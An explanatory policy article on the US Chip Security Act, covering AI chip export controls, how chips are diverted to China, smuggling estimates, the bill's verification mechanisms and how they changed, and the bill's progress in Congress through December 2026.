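# The Chip Security Act and location checks on exported AI chips

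## How the United States controls AI chip exports, and how chips are diverted

The Chip Security Act is a bill before the US Congress that would make the Commerce Department require checks on whether exported AI chips have gone on to China or another barred destination. It was introduced in May 2025. In November 2026, the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, named it as one of three chip bills he said Congress should pass. His call followed accusations, described in AsiaOne's *US lawmakers push China chip rules after Nvidia CEO allegations* (2026), that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had a relationship with a Chinese spy.

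### Licenses and control numbers

A data-center AI chip is built to do many simple calculations at once and to move data in and out of memory quickly, which suits it to training and running large AI models. The US government has restricted exports of such chips since October 2022, citing military concerns. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) finds that the chips could serve military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, the agency ties this risk to China's military modernization.

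The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces US export controls. To get an export license, which permits a particular transaction, the exporter describes the product, the recipient and the intended use, and BIS decides on the application together with other agencies. BIS also publishes how strictly it will review each kind of application. A "presumption of denial" means the applicant should expect a refusal, while "case-by-case review" means officials judge each sale individually. Applications to export advanced AI chips have no presumption of approval, according to *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate of the bill.

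Exporters find out which rules apply by classifying the product under a control number, a short code on a list that BIS maintains. The first digit gives the broad category (3 for electronics, 4 for computers), and the letter A marks physical goods. Number 3A090 covers AI chips above set performance levels, and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. Some products belong mainly under another number but contain a controlled chip. Paragraphs ending in ".z" cover these products, so a seller cannot avoid the controls by putting the chip in a server and classifying the server as networking equipment.

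Most of these chips are made outside the United States. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, puts the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's share of the world's advanced semiconductors at over 90 percent as of 2023. US law covers foreign-made chips through a foreign direct product rule. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a foreign-made item under 3A090 or 4A090 is subject to US controls if it is the direct product of listed US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant that is itself such a product. A server shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia can therefore be subject to US controls even if it never enters the United States.

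### Export, reexport, in-country transfer and diversion

Suppose a company in California sells a server with eight Nvidia chips to a data-center firm in Malaysia. The shipment is an export to Malaysia. But if the server is only passing through Malaysia on its way to Shenzhen, the Bureau of Industry and Security treats the shipment as an export to China.

If the Malaysian firm does take delivery and a year later ships the server to Thailand or China, that is a reexport, a shipment from one foreign country to another. If the firm instead sells the server to another company in Kuala Lumpur, the sale is an in-country transfer, even if the server never moves. Under the regulations, an in-country transfer is any change in an item's user or use within the same foreign country.

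A reexport or an in-country transfer can be lawful if the rules allow it or BIS has licensed it. Diversion is the movement of an exported chip to a place or user that its export authorization does not allow. Shipping an exported server on to China without a license is diversion, and so is giving it to a barred user in the same country.

The first leg, from California to Malaysia, is often legal, and whether it needs a license has varied. In January 2025 BIS issued a rule that would have extended license requirements to most of the world, but in May 2025 it announced that it was dropping the rule. The law firm Miller & Chevalier described this as a return to the position of December 2024, when sales to many destinations were permitted and strict controls applied to China and certain listed groups of countries. The Congressional Budget Office wrote in May 2026 that advanced AI chips require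 a license, though its estimate also allows for sellers who do not need one. When a sale needs no license, BIS has no application to examine and no chance to question the buyer before the server leaves.

### The usual route, and where the trail ends

Diversion usually starts with a company outside China that looks like an ordinary customer. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, modeled two such schemes. In one, smugglers use shell companies to buy fairly small lots of chips from resellers in various countries and send them on. In the other, they set up a working cloud-computing business as a front, buy large volumes directly from server builders or chipmakers, and reexport some of the chips. The second scheme is harder to detect because the front company has real customers and keeps some of the chips where it said they would be.

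The buyer then falsely tells the seller that the servers are for its own data center or a local client, and signs papers saying so. The servers go to an intermediary country where the purchase raises few questions. CSIS names the United Arab Emirates, Malaysia and Hong Kong as key hubs. A broker or freight company then arranges onward shipment. The methods at this stage can be crude. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) cites press interviews with Chinese sellers who described relabeling shipments as tea or toys.

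Sellers get warning signs of diversion. The official guidance of May 2025 flags transshipment, disguised end users and the misuse of data centers, according to Digital Policy Alert's summary, *Bureau of Industry and Security adopted industry guidance on preventing diversion*. Erich Grunewald, a co-author of the CNAS study, reviews alleged cases in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026). He finds that in most of them, a little-known company orders far more chips than it has any clear business use for, and gets them anyway.

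The seller and BIS generally lose track of a chip when the first foreign buyer takes delivery. Until then, there is an order, an invoice, a shipping record and perhaps a license application. After that, the buyer holds the best records and, in a diversion scheme, has a reason to falsify them. Nvidia may lose track of its chips sooner, because other companies build them into servers and distributors resell the servers. In June 2025 CNAS was still recommending that BIS require a report of each export, reexport and change of ownership of a controlled chip, so that the agency could track it past its first owner.

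BIS can investigate after delivery, but it has few people to do so. Its whole budget was $191 million when CNAS wrote. CNAS calculated that smugglers' likely profits from three reported cases were more than double what BIS spent in a year on enforcing export controls.

### How many chips reach China this way

Nobody counts smuggled chips, so every figure is an extrapolation from cases that journalists and prosecutors have found. CNAS estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The estimate came from a simulation that repeatedly drew random values for unknowns, such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders. As a check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, though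 CNAS called the data patchy and likely unreliable.

The newest full estimate of smuggled chips comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI. *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. H100-equivalents are the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

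Epoch AI reached that figure by combining two estimates, with more weight on the first. For the first, it added up the publicly alleged cases of diversion, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then discounted for false or overstated allegations and scaled up for undetected smuggling. Its central guess, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, was that about a quarter of diversion is detected. This gave a median of 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China's gray market by the number of chips each might sell in a year, and added an allowance for buyers who bypass the dealers. This gave 700,000.

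Epoch AI also compared its results with those of CNAS and of Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk. The table gives medians, with 90 percent ranges in brackets.

| | CNAS | Zakaria | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | uses the CNAS figure | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | no estimate | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
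| H100-equivalents, 2024 and 2025 | no estimate | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks because they share sources. Zakaria started from the CNAS number, and Epoch AI took its dealer counts and most of its sales volumes from CNAS. On the diversion side, the cases of the server maker Super Micro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed account for almost nine-tenths of the alleged total. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of Megaspeed's chips were diverted. The largest unknown is the share of smuggling that investigators have found. The true total is near the bottom of the range if they have found most of it, and near the top if they have found a tenth.

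Customs records provide a check that does not depend on press reports or indictments. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) compares Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap does not prove smuggling, because trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons such as different product codes, but it is at least the right order of magnitude. $3 billion would buy roughly 170,000 H100-equivalents at the ratio of price to computing power that Epoch AI used for the Super Micro servers. That is about a quarter of the median estimate, through Malaysia alone.

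Nvidia has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", a phrase in the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is defensible as a description of the world's supply, since Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips is about 3 percent of the global stock of AI chips, but the same chips are a large share of what China has. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, no longer disputes that smuggling happens. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

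### What Nvidia may lawfully sell to China

Nvidia can legally sell some chips to China, but the United States has changed which ones several times. The October 2022 controls stopped sales of the A100, then a leading AI chip. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had similar arithmetic performance but slower connections to other chips, and BIS then changed its rules to restrict those too, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* From April 2025, Nvidia also needed a license to sell the H20, another China-only model. The United States eased that restriction in July, and China then began restricting H20 imports itself.

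On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a much stronger chip, in return for a 25 percent fee to the US government, according to a law-firm note on JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January 15, 2026, sets the legal terms. BIS now reviews applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Total processing performance is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 and AMD's MI325X fall below both limits. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200 and B300, exceed both and remain under the presumption of denial.

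The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and the exporter has to certify several things:

- American customers will not wait longer for their orders because of the sale.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what US customers have received.
- An independent laboratory in the United States will test each shipment, by sampling if it chooses.
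- The Chinese recipient will screen its own customers to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely.

The easier review applies only to exports from the United States. Reexports and in-country transfers of the same chips to China remain under a presumption of denial. For example, an H200 can be lawfully sold from California to a licensed buyer in China, but sending one to that buyer from Malaysia without a license is diversion.

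Far fewer chips have reached China than BIS has approved. Records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026 list licenses for 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, out of 3.4 million companies had sought, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The licenses date from December 2025 to May 2026, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries are labeled "Approved, not shipped". Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that H200 exports to China had been "minimal" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Chinese restrictions are part of the reason. ByteDance and Tencent needed import licenses from Beijing when they got their first H200s in August, and Beijing required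 most of their allowance to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Grunewald estimated in November that about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new policy.

Chinese companies can also use restricted chips without importing them, by renting time on servers in Southeast Asia over the internet. Grunewald describes this as generally legal so long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China, and he estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Senators often speak of the two together. At the December hearing, the Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, listed smuggling, third-country intermediaries and "remote access workarounds" together (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen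 Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The Chip Security Act deals with the unlawful movement of chips, which does not occur when the lawful owner of a server in Malaysia rents it to a Chinese developer.

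## What the bill would require

The Chip Security Act is not law, and its wording has changed several times since May 2025. Its House sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan, offered the June 28, 2026 version as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill to which Congress often attaches other measures. That version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), is 24 pages long. Many of those pages cover consultations and reports, and the requirement itself is one long sentence.

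The final wording may differ again. *Tech* (2026), a news item on Senator Jim Banks's website, cites sources who said in July 2026 that the Chip Security Act would also be in the manager's amendment to the Senate's NDAA. A manager's amendment is a package of changes that the senators in charge of a bill propose together. In early December, lawmakers were still trying to add the chip bills to the year-end defense package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

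### The central duty

The bill would require the Secretary of Commerce, within a year of enactment, to mandate a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that moves to or within a foreign country. A covered chip is a data-center AI chip or a computer containing one. A chip security mechanism is any accepted way to check for diversion, such as an inspector's visit or a network signal. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether the chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern. A destination of concern is a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or another country that the Secretary names.

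The bill gives this order to the Secretary, so companies would have nothing to comply with until Commerce issued a rule. The June 2026 text also does not specify which companies would have to act. For the server sold from California to Malaysia in the earlier example, Commerce could make Nvidia, the server's builder, or the Malaysian buyer responsible for the check. When proposing the rule, the Secretary would have to ask the public which companies should be responsible and how they should share information securely. The proposal would also have to explain how the checks would work in countries whose privacy or data laws restrict what a company can send abroad.

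The duty applies when a chip is exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country, so chips already abroad would need a mechanism only if they were reexported or transferred after the rule took effect. A server that reached Malaysia in 2025 would not need one while it stayed there with the same owner, but it would if the owner then sold it to another Malaysian firm.

The bill would not require the mechanism to detect every kind of diversion. If a Malaysian firm hands a server to a barred company in Kuala Lumpur, it has diverted the chips, but they have not reached a destination of concern unless the Secretary has put Malaysia on the list. A mechanism that checked only for shipment to China would meet the requirement but miss this transfer.

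The bill has no separate provision for chips sold lawfully to China. An H200 that Nvidia sells under license to a Chinese company is in a destination of concern as soon as it arrives, and proof that it is in China does not show whether the licensed buyer still has it. To detect diversion within China, Commerce would need a check that identifies the chip's user.

The bill would also limit Commerce's first requirement to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. If the bill became law on January 1, 2027, a method perfected that summer could not be included, even though the requirement might not start until the following January. Newer methods could be added only in a later round of what the bill calls enhancements.

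### Which products count

The bill identifies the products it covers by export control number. It lists 3A090, 4A090 and 5A002.z, the last of which is for products with encryption features that contain a controlled chip. It also covers the related ".z" numbers and any "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" items, so renumbering alone would not exempt a product.

Some products that share these numbers are exempt:

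- chips and computers that nobody designed or marketed for data centers
- central processing units, the general-purpose processors found in every computer
- network switch chips whose main function is to route traffic

A graphics card for video games is exempt under the first of these, even if it is fast enough to fall under 3A090. The Secretary must "routinely modify" the definition to keep it to data-center products. An exporter would therefore have to check what the product was made and sold for, as well as its control number.

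The House draft of July 2025 exempted products that were not *marketed* for AI data centers, which might have let a company avoid the rule by advertising a data-center chip for some other use. The June 2026 wording, "designed or marketed", would still cover that chip because of its design.

### Four accepted kinds of check

The definition of a chip security mechanism in the June 2026 text gives four examples:

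- Periodic on-site audits or inventories at the place where the authorized user is supposed to keep the chips.
- Periodic company attestations, which are formal statements that all of a firm's covered chips are accounted for and under its control.
- Location verification by "ping", a short network message. A landmark server, meaning a trusted computer at a known place, times the chip's reply to limit how far away the chip can be.
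- Any other mechanism, or combination of mechanisms, that the Secretary finds can show "with significant confidence" that a chip has not gone illegally to a destination of concern.

Only the network check necessarily involves a signal from the chip. Commerce could carry out the bill with audits and attestations alone, in which case no chip would report its position, though news coverage often presents the bill as a tracking requirement. Commerce would choose the method, so an exporter could not simply pick the cheapest one. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blogger's critique of the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026, likewise describes inspections as one of about four options from which Commerce would choose.

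The bill sets its most detailed conditions for attestations. The attesting company can be American, a subsidiary of an American company, or another company that the Secretary considers reliable. The Secretary must also find that the American company or its subsidiaries have certified, in a verifiable way, that they keep continuous and secure control of the chips, including their operation, repair and disposal. A large American cloud company that runs its own data center in Japan could probably meet these conditions, but a company that sells servers and loses track of them after delivery could not.

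The bill is less clear about foreign companies. It lets a reliable foreign company attest, but the condition about control mentions only American companies and their subsidiaries. This could mean that the foreign company can attest without certifying control, or that an American company must still control the chips. Commerce would have to settle this in its rule. Under the first reading, a foreign data-center owner could vouch for its own chips if the Secretary trusted it.

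Commerce may vary the mechanism "by geographical region and by party", according to national security interests, foreign policy and the risk of diversion. For example, it could accept an attestation from an established American company in Germany while requiring network checks and audits from a new cloud firm in Malaysia. This flexibility fits the alleged smuggling cases, in which most buyers were little-known companies, but it also gives foreign governments and large customers a reason to lobby for lighter requirements.

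### How Commerce's own report limits the duty

Under the bill's central sentence, Commerce must impose the requirement only "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" in a report that Commerce itself sends to Congress a few months earlier. This qualification could matter more than any of the listed mechanisms.

For the report, the Secretary must first assess possible mechanisms and their costs. The Secretary must consult the public, companies in the chip supply chain, security and privacy specialists, and academic and government researchers. The report must then recommend a set of mechanisms that would "effectively detect diversion and smuggling", be technically feasible and cost-effective, and ensure American technology leadership.

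If the report recommends network checks for high-risk buyers and attestations for everyone else, Commerce would have to require both. If it concludes that only attestations are cost-effective, Commerce could meet its obligation by requiring only attestations. Recommending nothing would ignore the instruction to propose mechanisms that work, but an unwilling Secretary could credibly cite the tests of cost and technology leadership to justify recommending very little.

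The version that the House committee approved in March 2026 had a stricter qualification: the duty applied "to the maximum extent practicable", as Rehman quotes it. A Secretary who wanted a weaker check would therefore have had to argue that a stronger one was impracticable. Under the June wording, it is enough that Commerce did not recommend the stronger one.

Outsiders would have little chance to challenge the report in court. The June text applies section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US export control law, to the new requirements. That section exempts export control decisions from most of the ordinary law on federal rulemaking, including its provisions for judicial review. If the Secretary were reluctant to act, pressure would have to come mainly from Congress.

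Still, there is a reasonable case for the qualification, because Congress would be ordering a technical system before Commerce had studied it. If the study found that one of the methods was easy to fool or harmful to customers' security, an unqualified duty might force Commerce to use it anyway. A narrower exception for methods that fail a technical test would have dealt with this problem without letting Commerce decide the whole scope of the duty.

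### The calendar

All the deadlines run from the date of enactment. The table shows the latest permitted dates if the bill became law on January 1, 2027.

| Latest date | Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| July 30, 2027 | Commerce sends Congress its report and recommendations | 210 days |
| September 28, 2027 | Commerce publishes a proposed rule | 270 days |
| January 1, 2028 | Commerce issues the final rule, and the duty begins | One year |
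| January 1, 2029 | Commerce completes and reports its first assessment of enhancements | Two years |
| January 1, 2031 | Last date to require enhancements from that assessment, if Commerce finished it on January 1, 2029 | Two more years |

Commerce would repeat the assessment of enhancements every year through January 2032. A separate provision would require the Defense Department to report by June 30, 2027, and annually after that, on how China's missile service, the Rocket Force, uses AI. That report would not affect chip exporters' duties.

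The first year would be tight for Commerce, which would have 60 days to turn its report into a proposed rule and then 95 days to collect comments, revise the proposal and publish the final version. Companies could have even less time because the bill gives them no separate period to prepare. If Commerce used its full year, exporters might first see the final requirements on the day they took effect. The bill also sets no consequence for missing a deadline, and a late rule would delay the checks.

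Rehman considers the schedule far too slow and wants Commerce to act well ahead of it, as the bill would allow. The objection is strongest for the enhancements, because under the schedule in the table, an improved mechanism might not be required until four years after enactment. By then, smugglers would have had three years to study the first one.

### Records, reports and penalties

The bill would let the Secretary keep a record of the location and current end user of every covered chip sent abroad, including chips that have passed from the first foreign buyer to someone else. The Secretary could also verify a chip's ownership and location directly.

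To build the record, Commerce could demand information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting a covered chip, or in transferring it under license. The *Chip Security Act* that Huizenga introduced in the House in May 2025 would have let the Secretary demand information only from people who had received a license or other authorization. The newer wording also covers companies whose sales need no license, and distributors and server builders that know where a machine went after Nvidia sold the chips inside it.

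Commerce would not have to keep a record of who is supposed to have each chip, because the text uses "may" throughout this part. Rehman argues that the record should be compulsory, since it would help with enforcement now and could help countries verify an AI treaty later. The enforcement argument is strong because inspectors could compare the record with what they found in a data center. Without it, BIS could learn that a group of chips had passed a check but not whether others were missing.

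The drafters seem to have been unsure what the record should contain. In August 2025, they left a bracketed question in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), an earlier attempt to add the bill to the NDAA: "What is the record that is required to be maintained?" The June 2026 text gives only a partial answer, listing examples such as the identity of the end user and essential information about the security mechanism.

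Commerce could also decide whether to require reports of suspected diversion. Its final rule "may include" a requirement that companies notify BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has *not* gone illegally to a destination of concern. Companies would first get a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. They might also have to report evidence of tampering, such as an attempt to fake a chip's location.

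This requirement could be powerful if Commerce adopted it, because the exporter would not need evidence that anyone had moved the chip. If the server in Malaysia stopped answering network checks and its owner could not explain why, that alone would eventually lead to a report. Under the May 2025 text, the exporter had to report only if it obtained "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, was with the wrong user or had been tampered with. An exporter that asked no questions might never have obtained such information.

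Breaking the new rules would violate the Export Control Reform Act. The maximum civil penalty under that law is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a $50 million server order, the maximum would be $100 million. BIS can also take away a company's right to export. Willful violations are crimes, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. These penalties are serious even for a large company, but they would matter only to the extent that Commerce's rule set definite requirements.

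The bill gives BIS no money for the work. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the version approved in March would cost $12 million from 2026 to 2031 if Congress provided the funds. That averages $2 million a year, about 1 percent of BIS's 2025 budget. That could cover writing rules and reviewing reports but not inspecting data centers around the world, so companies would do most of the checking.

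### The waiver

The Secretary could waive any requirement of the bill after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy. The June 2026 text requires the Secretary to determine all of the following:

- The mechanisms place an undue burden on American competitiveness.
- Their use is inconsistent with the national security interests of the United States.
- The government's other export control powers have not solved the problem of foreign AI chips that are free of the bill's requirements and available in sufficient volume.

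The last condition reflects the drafters' concern that customers, such as a data-center company in the Gulf, might buy chips from a foreign competitor to avoid the audits or network checks that came with American ones. If enough customers did this, the United States would lose sales, and the replacement chips would have no checks. The Secretary would have to assess foreign competition every year, and these assessments would provide some of the evidence for or against a waiver.

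At least 30 days before using the waiver, the Secretary would have to send Congress a written notice with a "detailed quantitative analysis" of the reasons. The committees that receive it would have time to hold a hearing or pressure the Secretary, but Congress could not stop the waiver without passing another law. The bill sets no end date for a waiver, so one could last until a Secretary withdrew it.

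Taken literally, the conditions are demanding, because the Secretary would have to show a real supply of rival chips and explain why measures against those chips had not been enough. A general complaint from industry about costs would not meet that test. In practice, the conditions offer weaker protection, because the Secretary makes all the determinations and the bill limits judicial review. A Secretary who disliked the requirement could avoid it more easily by recommending only light mechanisms in the first report.

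### What the bill does not order

The bill includes limits that address some of chip companies' objections. It does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch, which lets someone disable a chip remotely; geofencing, which makes a chip work only inside permitted areas; or anything else that may hinder what a chip can do or "meaningfully undermine" its cybersecurity. A chip that failed a location check would keep working, and the failure would lead to an investigation.

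The bill also does not call for location checks that need physical changes to hardware. Nvidia would not have to redesign a chip or add a tracking device to a server, but it might have to supply new software or firmware, the low-level code that runs a device. The July 2025 draft excluded any "hardware-based" location check, which could have ruled out software that relies on security circuits already in the chip. The newer wording allows such software if it requires no changes to the hardware.

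The mechanism requirement would not apply to companies that only manufacture chips, such as TSMC, which makes chips to other companies' designs. It would apply to a company that designs and makes its own covered chips.

The requirements would also not apply to covered chips in the United States. An American data center could install thousands of H200s without any mechanism for checking their location. This spares domestic users the cost, but it leaves an opening for a smuggler who buys servers from an American reseller and secretly ships them abroad. That export would break both the new rule and the existing ones, but the servers might have no mechanism to reveal where they went.

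These limits are weaker than prohibitions. They appear under the heading "rules of construction", which covers provisions that guide how courts and officials read a law. Under each one, nothing in the bill may be construed to *direct* the Secretary to take a particular action. The bill would therefore not oblige Commerce to require a kill switch, but it would not forbid Commerce from doing so under some other power. Another item on the same list preserves the Secretary's other enforcement authority. To guarantee against kill switches, the bill would need to state that the Secretary "may not" require them.

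### How the text has changed

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on May 8, and the House version from the same month was nearly the same. The main difference was that the Senate bill had Commerce coordinate its later assessments with the Secretary of Defense. In July 2025, a draft substitute, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), added the list of accepted mechanisms, the waiver and most of the limits. The table compares the two House texts of 2025 with the version of June 2026.

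| | May 2025 | July 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the duty | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What the mechanism must check | Location | Location | Illegal diversion to a destination of concern |
| Accepted mechanisms | No list | Four kinds, with attestations only from American companies and their subsidiaries | Four kinds, with attestations also from other companies the Secretary considers reliable |
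| Link to Commerce's recommendations | None | None | Duty applies only to the extent consistent with them |
| Diversion reports | Required of license holders | Required of license holders | Optional in the final rule |
| Later enhancements | Mandatory if the Secretary finds them appropriate | Mandatory if the Secretary finds them appropriate | Discretionary |
| Waiver | None | Available after new controls on foreign-made chips, with seven days' notice | Available after findings on competitiveness, security and foreign supply, with 30 days' notice |
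| Kill switches, geofencing and hardware changes | No limits | Not ordered | Not ordered |

The link to Commerce's recommendations weakens the duty most, because it affects everything else Commerce has to do. Congress would still order a system of checks, but Commerce would largely decide how strict it was. Making the reports optional is the next most serious loss, because a check is of little use to BIS if the company that runs it does not have to report a failure. The March 2026 version required Commerce to put a reporting requirement in the final rule, but the June text changed "includes" to "may include".

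The bill's provisions on enhancements weakened in stages. The May 2025 version would have required Commerce to study workload verification, which means checking what kind of computation a chip is running. Commerce would also have had to study a way to change how a chip works after someone has acquired it illegally, which could have included disabling it. The August 2025 draft dropped both methods but still said Commerce "shall" require any enhancements it identifies. By March 2026 "shall" had become "may", so Commerce could find a better mechanism appropriate and still not require it.

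Moving the deadline from 180 days to one year delays the requirement without reducing it. For a bill enacted on January 1, 2027, the original text would have required location verification by June 30, 2027, a month before the first report is due under the current schedule. The delay gives more time to smugglers, who take about 140,000 chips to China every six months at Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025, although even a good system would miss some of those. But the longer schedule allows time for a study and a proposed rule, neither of which the May 2025 text included before its first deadline.

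The switch from location to diversion partly clarifies the bill. The July 2025 draft called for mechanisms that "implement location verification" and listed company attestations among them, although a signed statement does not verify a location in any ordinary sense. The June 2026 text removes this contradiction by focusing on whether the chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern, which an audit or an attestation can at least address. But the new wording also narrows the duty, because a chip in the wrong data center in the right country would have failed a strict location check but can pass a check that covers only movement to China.

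Most of the other wording changes make the bill clearer. The May 2025 text required companies to have their chips "outfitted with" mechanisms before export, which suggests a feature inside the product. Since July 2025, the text has required that a mechanism "secure" the chip, which covers an inspector's visit as well as software. The exemption for pure manufacturers clarifies who is responsible without reducing the number of chips that need checks. The June text also corrects a mistake in the August 2025 draft, which made the report on enhancements due a year before the assessment it was supposed to describe.

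A few changes made the bill stronger. Commerce gained the power to demand information from the whole supply chain, and the text now states that a breach violates the Export Control Reform Act. The waiver makes the bill weaker than the May 2025 version, which had none, but it is harder to use than the waiver in the July 2025 draft. Under that draft, the Secretary first had to issue a foreign direct product rule for AI chips. If the rule did not solve the problem of competing foreign chips, the Secretary could waive the bill's requirements on a week's notice. The June text requires evidence that all the government's export control powers had fallen short, and 30 days' notice to Congress.

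The Senate bill as introduced still has the 180-day deadline, mandatory reports from license holders and no waiver. If the final defense bill kept those provisions, exporters would face a much firmer duty than under the House text of June 2026.

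## The bill in Congress, from May 2025 to December 2026

The Chip Security Act has had supporters in both parties from the start, but by early December 2026 Congress had still not enacted it. Its backers tried and failed to attach it to the annual defense bill, the NDAA, in 2025. They tried again in 2026 with a package of three chip measures, which stalled in the Senate in July and was revived at the end of the year, after the accusations about Jensen Huang.

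### The sponsors and their reasons

Tom Cotton, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced the Senate bill, S. 1705. He presented it as a way to sell more American chips abroad. He argued that if the government could tell whether exported chips had been diverted, it could let more countries buy them without giving up security. BIS dropped its plan for wider license requirements in the same month, which helped his argument because with fewer checks before a sale, the government would have to rely more on checks afterwards.

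Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, led the House bill, H.R. 3447. Huizenga said the United States needed safeguards against buyers who get around its export controls. Foster argued that the technology to keep powerful chips out of the wrong hands already existed. The May 2025 text was closer to Foster's argument than later versions, which also accept audits and signed statements.

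The bill's six other original cosponsors in the House were Republicans John Moolenaar of Michigan, Rick Crawford of Arkansas and Darin LaHood of Illinois, and Democrats Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, Ted Lieu of California and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey. Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, and Crawford, who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, helped lead the House investigation of Huang in November 2026.

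The House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee handle export control law, while the Armed Services committees write the defense bill. By custom, the Armed Services committees do not add another committee's measure over the objections of its leaders. The Chip Security Act could therefore have wide support and still be left out of the defense bill if the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee withheld support.

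### The failed attempt of 2025

Huizenga's amendment of August 2025 was the first attempt to pass the Chip Security Act as part of the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Any House member can submit an amendment to the NDAA, but the House Rules Committee decides which ones get a vote. The NDAA that Congress passed in December 2025 did not include the Chip Security Act, and in spring 2026 its sponsors were still trying to pass it as a separate bill.

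The larger chip fight that year was over the Gain AI Act, a proposal from Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, to give American buyers priority in buying advanced chips. The Senate included it in its version of the defense bill, but negotiators removed it from the final version. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says Nvidia had lobbied for the removal with White House backing. Banks later said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the bill.

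The Gain AI Act had got further than the Chip Security Act did in the summer of 2026, because the full Senate had passed a bill containing it. Negotiators still dropped it in the last weeks of talks. When Nvidia and the White House both oppose a chip measure, its inclusion in a Senate bill is therefore weak evidence that it will become law.

### A unanimous committee

On March 26, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 3447 by 42 votes to 0. The vote came days after the indictment in the Super Micro case, in which prosecutors alleged that servers had gone to China illegally. The indictment gave members a recent example of the problem, but it cannot explain much of the bill's support, because four Republicans and four Democrats had sponsored the bill ten months earlier.

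The March text was also easier to approve unanimously than the original would have been, because it left the choice of method to Commerce. Members who wanted every chip to report its position and members who thought a yearly inventory was enough could both vote for it. The vote therefore showed that the committee agreed on checking for diversion, but not how strict a check its members wanted.

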